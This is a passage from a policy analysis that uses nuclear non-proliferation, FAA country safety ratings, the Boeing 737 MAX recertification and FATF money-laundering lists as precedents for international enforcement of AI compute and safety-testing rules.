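The nuclear record is an imperfect guide to compute because the two technologies differ. As O'Keefe acknowledges, chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and there are far more of them to watch. Most countries have no plant that can enrich uranium. The IAEA covers about 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide, whereas Chinese data centres alone received about two million AI chips in half a year.

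Wide commercial use of a technology also gives its supplier more leverage. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civil nuclear programme attracts scrutiny and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. A country whose banks and hospitals run on American chips would likewise be badly hurt by losing them. But reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, while an installed chip keeps working without its supplier. Rented compute is more like reactor fuel, because the supplier can cut it off.

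The IAEA's thresholds are also stable, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends largely on physics. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months. If the IAEA's 25 kg threshold fell at that rate, it would be below 400 grams after four years, and inspectors would have to find and guard ever smaller amounts.

Breaking a nuclear rule often leaves physical evidence. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, and a nuclear test shakes the ground. Skipping an AI safety test leaves no comparable evidence. The damage a nuclear weapon does to a city is also well known, while no AI accident has yet made the harm from breaking a safety rule as obvious. This makes it harder for a government to justify cutting off a good customer.

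The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required little sacrifice from most of its members. Gibbons notes that more than 30 states pursued nuclear weapons in some form, out of roughly 190 in the world, so about five in six gave up something they had never pursued. Nearly every government wants advanced AI, so a rule that delayed it would require a sacrifice from most members (a higher c in the compliance condition). A narrow rule, such as a ban on releasing models that can help design a biological weapon, would be closer to the nuclear case because few governments want their citizens to have such weapons.

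The United States and China have no joint policy on AI like the one Washington and Moscow had on nuclear weapons, and other governments can already turn to Chinese models. But rivals can change their minds. In the 1960s China openly favoured the spread of nuclear weapons as a way to limit American power, but it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

Coe and Vaynman's argument about selective proliferation could apply to the most dangerous AI models. If the United States lets only its friends have them and China answers by publishing its own, both countries will face more hackers and terrorists with powerful tools. The two countries would then share an interest in limits, as the superpowers did. The superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba before they agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 19 years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

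## Aviation safety and money-laundering rules

The United States has done little to enforce reactor safety abroad, but it has enforced an international safety standard in civil aviation for more than 30 years. It has leverage because foreign airlines want to serve the American market. Rules against money laundering rely on a similar threat, since foreign banks may avoid a country whose laws fall short. In both fields, the United States has also failed to meet standards it expects of others, so they offer some evidence about how much such a failure matters.

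### How the FAA rates other countries

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, began rating other countries in 1992, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022). It rates every country whose airlines fly to the United States or have applied to do so. It also rates countries whose airlines codeshare with American ones, meaning one airline sells seats on the other's flights under its own name.

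FAA inspectors assess whether a country's regulator can supervise its airlines, rather than assessing the airlines themselves. They use eight elements from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, these include aviation law, trained staff, licensing, regular surveillance and a way of resolving safety problems. Almost every government has accepted ICAO's standards by joining the organisation.

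A country that passes is in Category 1, and one that fails is in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, as the Flight Safety Foundation explained when Costa Rica failed in 2019. But they can't add routes or flights, or switch to larger aircraft, and American airlines have to stop selling seats on the foreign airlines' flights. The penalty hurts most when an airline is trying to grow.

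### Thailand and Mexico

In December 2015, the FAA lowered the Category 1 rating Thailand had held since 1997, partly because the Thai regulator had too few technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). ICAO had issued its own warning about Thailand in June 2015 and lifted it in October 2017, but the FAA did not change its rating then.

The FAA began a full reassessment only in November 2024 and found 36 problems, according to the aviation analysts at CAPA in *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA* (2025). Thailand revised its regulations, and the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand says a final assessment from 10 to 12 March 2025 closed every finding. Thailand announced its return to Category 1 on 22 April, more than nine years after the downgrade.

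The downgrade did little harm to Thai airlines in the United States. Thai Airways had ended its loss-making American flights shortly beforehand and had no immediate plans to resume them, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1*. But some other governments, including South Korea's, follow the FAA's rating, according to The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025). A bad American rating could therefore hurt Thai airlines in markets that mattered more to them.

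Mexico had much more at stake, since the United States is its airlines' main foreign market. The FAA downgraded it in May 2021 and restored its Category 1 rating 28 months later, on 14 September 2023. Meanwhile, the FAA sent experts several times, and Mexico changed its aviation law. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) says the programme tests for minimum ICAO standards, "not FAA regulations". Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation* reports that the FAA never published details of what Mexico had got wrong.

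Mexico fixed its problems faster than Thailand, which fits the compliance condition because losing access hurt Mexico more. But two cases can't establish this, and Thailand's regulator may have had more to fix.

The FAA spent staff time helping Mexico to end the penalty, and Delta, which sold seats on Aeromexico's flights, lost business. Both facts count against reading the penalty as protectionism, even though American airlines could keep adding flights to Mexico while their Mexican competitors could not.

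### Did the ratings make flying safer?

The FAA calls the programme "proven" but cites no study that links it to fewer accidents. Such a study would be difficult because crashes are rare. Suppose a country's airlines make 200,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per million flights, or about two in ten years. If better supervision halved the risk, they would have about one, but luck alone could easily produce that difference. Researchers could pool data from many countries, but flying became safer almost everywhere over the same decades, whatever rating a country had.

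There is better evidence that penalties improve regulators than that they prevent crashes. Thailand and Mexico both fixed weaknesses in their aviation regulators only after the FAA penalised the two countries. A regulator with enough inspectors plausibly prevents some crashes, but nobody knows how many.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators also certify the design of each new aircraft. *Canadian and European Regulators to Certify Boeing 737 Max Changes* (Reints, 2019) notes that they customarily accepted the certificate of the country that built it. This saved much duplicate work, and only a handful of countries have agencies able to check a modern airliner. Much of the world therefore relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft.

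Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. After the second, the FAA told the world that the MAX was still airworthy, but China grounded it on 11 March. The European Union's regulator, EASA, followed on 12 March and Canada early on 13 March, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA was the last to ground it, later that day, once investigators had evidence that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways. CAPA's *Aviation safety regulators may diverge over Boeing 737 MAX's return* describes China's decision as the end of a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow the manufacturer's home regulator.

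Later revelations did more damage than the three-day delay. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees make key assessments of the software that malfunctioned in both crashes. A congressional committee called the certification "grossly insufficient" (Levin, Ryan and Philip, 2020, *Last to ground the Max a Year Ago, FAA's global status shaken*). On 1 April 2019 EASA told the FAA that there would be "no delegation" this time and set four conditions for the aircraft's return, according to a news report carried on Slashdot.

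Checks by foreign regulators changed the rules for flying the Boeing 737 MAX. Canada's transport minister began calling for simulator training for MAX pilots in April 2019, when the FAA did not require it, but the FAA eventually made it mandatory. Canada also wanted pilots to be able to silence a warning that could distract them in an emergency. The FAA thought this would create new risks, but Canada and Europe allowed it.

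When the FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, most other regulators waited. Australia's regulator said it would consider EASA's position, according to Reuters' *FAA's global dominance fades*. Canada and Europe approved the aircraft two months later, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

There were other reasons for this besides the FAA's failure. Airbus had made EASA a serious rival long before 2019, and China was building its own airliner and may have wanted to be taken seriously as a regulator. But EASA and Canada had the expertise all along, and mostly chose not to use it on American aircraft until they doubted that the FAA had done its job.

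The rating programme, by contrast, survived. The FAA downgraded Costa Rica two months after it grounded the MAX, and Mexico two years later, and both governments worked to regain their rating. The FAA lost much of what Lake would call authority, since others no longer took its word on aircraft design, but it kept its leverage because foreign airlines still wanted to fly to the United States.

### Certification as a trade threat

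In January 2026 President Trump threatened to decertify new Canadian-made aircraft and put a 50 per cent tariff on them until Canada approved four business jets from the American company Gulfstream (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026)). Two weeks later the head of Bombardier, the Canadian manufacturer most at risk, expected Canada to approve the jets soon. In September Trump threatened to ban Bombardier's sales unless it built its aircraft in the United States, according to Associated Press' *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier despite its extensive U.S. footprint* (2026).

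Neither threat rested on a safety problem with the Canadian aircraft. Canada was under pressure to approve a foreign design quickly, although it had learned from the MAX to take its time. A government that saw this would have reason to ask whether the next American safety decision was about safety. The threats also raise q, the chance of losing access despite compliance, because Bombardier's aircraft had already met American standards.

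### How the money-laundering lists work

The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop criminals from passing drug profits through banks. It has 40 recommendations, a staff of about 65 in Paris and no power to fine anyone. Teams of experts from other countries and international bodies review each country roughly once a decade. FATF then publishes two lists of countries with weak controls.

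FATF's black list contains countries that have not cooperated. In June 2025 these were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to ICBA's *FATF updates money laundering, terrorist financing lists* (2025). The grey list contains countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and accept closer monitoring. FATF does not tell banks to stop dealing with grey-listed countries.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that banks punish listed countries anyway. Foreign banks see a greater risk, so they check payments more closely or move their money elsewhere. Local banks then press their government to change the law. Morse found that listing led international banks to move resources away and significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Morse's later book follows this process in Thailand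 and the Philippines, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022).

Researchers disagree about how much money leaves a country after it is listed. Morse estimated that listing reduced a country's cross-border bank liabilities by about 14 per cent. When other researchers reran the analysis on 2,680 quarterly observations instead of 656, the estimated fall shrank to under 3 per cent and could have been due to chance. They argued that banks already had many competing lists and bought detailed checks on individual customers. On this view, governments change their laws because they believe listing will hurt them, whether or not it does.

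In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) used more frequent data and did find a cost. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP after a country joined the grey list, mostly in emerging and developing economies. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the fall reversed when the country left the list. The cost therefore seems real, though it varies widely between countries. None of this research measures whether criminals laundered less money.

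### Who gets listed

FATF's first black list, in 2000 and 2001, named 23 countries and territories, none of them FATF members. Critics said politics played too great a role, and *FATF passes NCCT list to World Bank and IMF* describes how responsibility for the list moved to those two institutions amid such charges.

The present system has a better record. Morse counted at least 18 official American allies on the grey list, and FATF added Turkey, a NATO member, in 2021 and the United Arab Emirates in 2022. The United States can argue over technical points in the reviews, but it can't easily get a friendly country off the list.

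In February 2019 the European Commission proposed its own list of 23 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories, but EU governments rejected it within weeks. Rich countries have also fared well under FATF's system. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on the rule about identifying the owners of companies, but the United States has never been on either of FATF's lists. FATF can defend this, because the rule is one of 40 recommendations and it lists countries for failing many. Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) complain in *Do Things Fall Apart?* that few scholars have studied the politics and biases of listing.

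### Who would set up an untraceable company?

The rule about owners matters because of shell companies, which exist on paper and do no business of their own. Most are legal and harmless, but if nobody recorded who controls a company, the police can trace dirty money to it and no further. FATF therefore expects governments to be able to find the real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up shell companies ask their customers for identification.

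In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which documents they would need. They randomly varied the emails. Some appeared to come from a low-risk country such as Norway, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned FATF's rules or offered extra money for secrecy. They counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, and as non-compliant if it asked for none.

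Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for no identification. The researchers also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of an untraceable company.

| Where the firms were | Approaches needed for one offer | Share of emails that produced an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 4.0% |
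| Developing countries | 12 | 8.3% |
| Rich countries | 7.8 | 12.8% |
| United States, tested separately | 10.9 | 9.2% |

No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an untraceable company. The American figure looks better than the average for rich countries only because 77 per cent of the emails to American firms got no answer. Of the emails that were answered, 41.5 per cent produced an offer that required no identification, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Firms rarely stayed silent out of caution, since about nine in ten of those that didn't reply also ignored a harmless follow-up email.

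Poor countries enforced the rule better than rich ones, so enforcement can't be very expensive. The researchers concluded that rich countries were unwilling to enforce it.

Mentioning FATF's rules or penalties in the emails had no significant effect on how many firms offered an untraceable company. In the United States, however, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, cut such offers from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of emails. Firms seem to have responded to an enforcer that could reach them. The experiment ended when a firm made an offer, so it can't show how many of these firms would have asked for a passport before taking payment.

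### Ten years later

Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with over 5,400 emails. The share that produced an offer requiring no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two samples differed, so the decline in compliance may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement after a decade in which many governments tightened their laws.

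Findley and colleagues also compare the first experiment's results with a score for each country's financial laws in 2010. Countries with stricter laws did somewhat better, but the laws explained only about 17 per cent of the variation. Among the major centres, the United States fell furthest short of its own laws. The tax havens had tightened their laws under pressure from FATF and especially the United States, and their firms mostly obeyed. Findley and colleagues describe this as double standards.

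Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most American companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the requirement only for foreign companies registered there. The November 2026 chip rule similarly exempts American buyers.

### A shared rule, an impartial assessor and a leader that complies

A rule that governments accept in advance seems to help most when they need to fix failings. Thailand could work through 36 findings because it knew the ICAO standard behind them, and it returned to Category 1 once it had resolved them. Malaysia has no such list for chips. But a shared rule doesn't change conduct by itself, and the shell-company firms ignored a reminder of theirs.

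An assessor can belong to the dominant state and still be credible. The FAA is an American agency, yet Thailand and Mexico accepted its findings, probably because it measured them against standards set by another body. Experts from several countries write FATF's reviews, which is a further safeguard. The FAA lost its credibility on aircraft design when people learned that it had relied on the manufacturer's staff. AI testing carries the same risk, because governments often depend on developers for access, expertise and information about what a model can do.

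The evidence on self-restraint fits Lake's theory of accepted authority less well. Tax havens obeyed the ownership rule better than the United States, which had pushed them into it, so a dominant state can make small, dependent places comply without complying itself. This undermined the rule's purpose, because a criminal turned away by every firm in Jersey could write instead to firms in Delaware or Wyoming, which were among the most likely to help.

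The gap would be larger for AI because so much of the world's compute is in the United States. A testing rule that every other country followed but that did not bind American developers would miss most of the models it was meant to cover.
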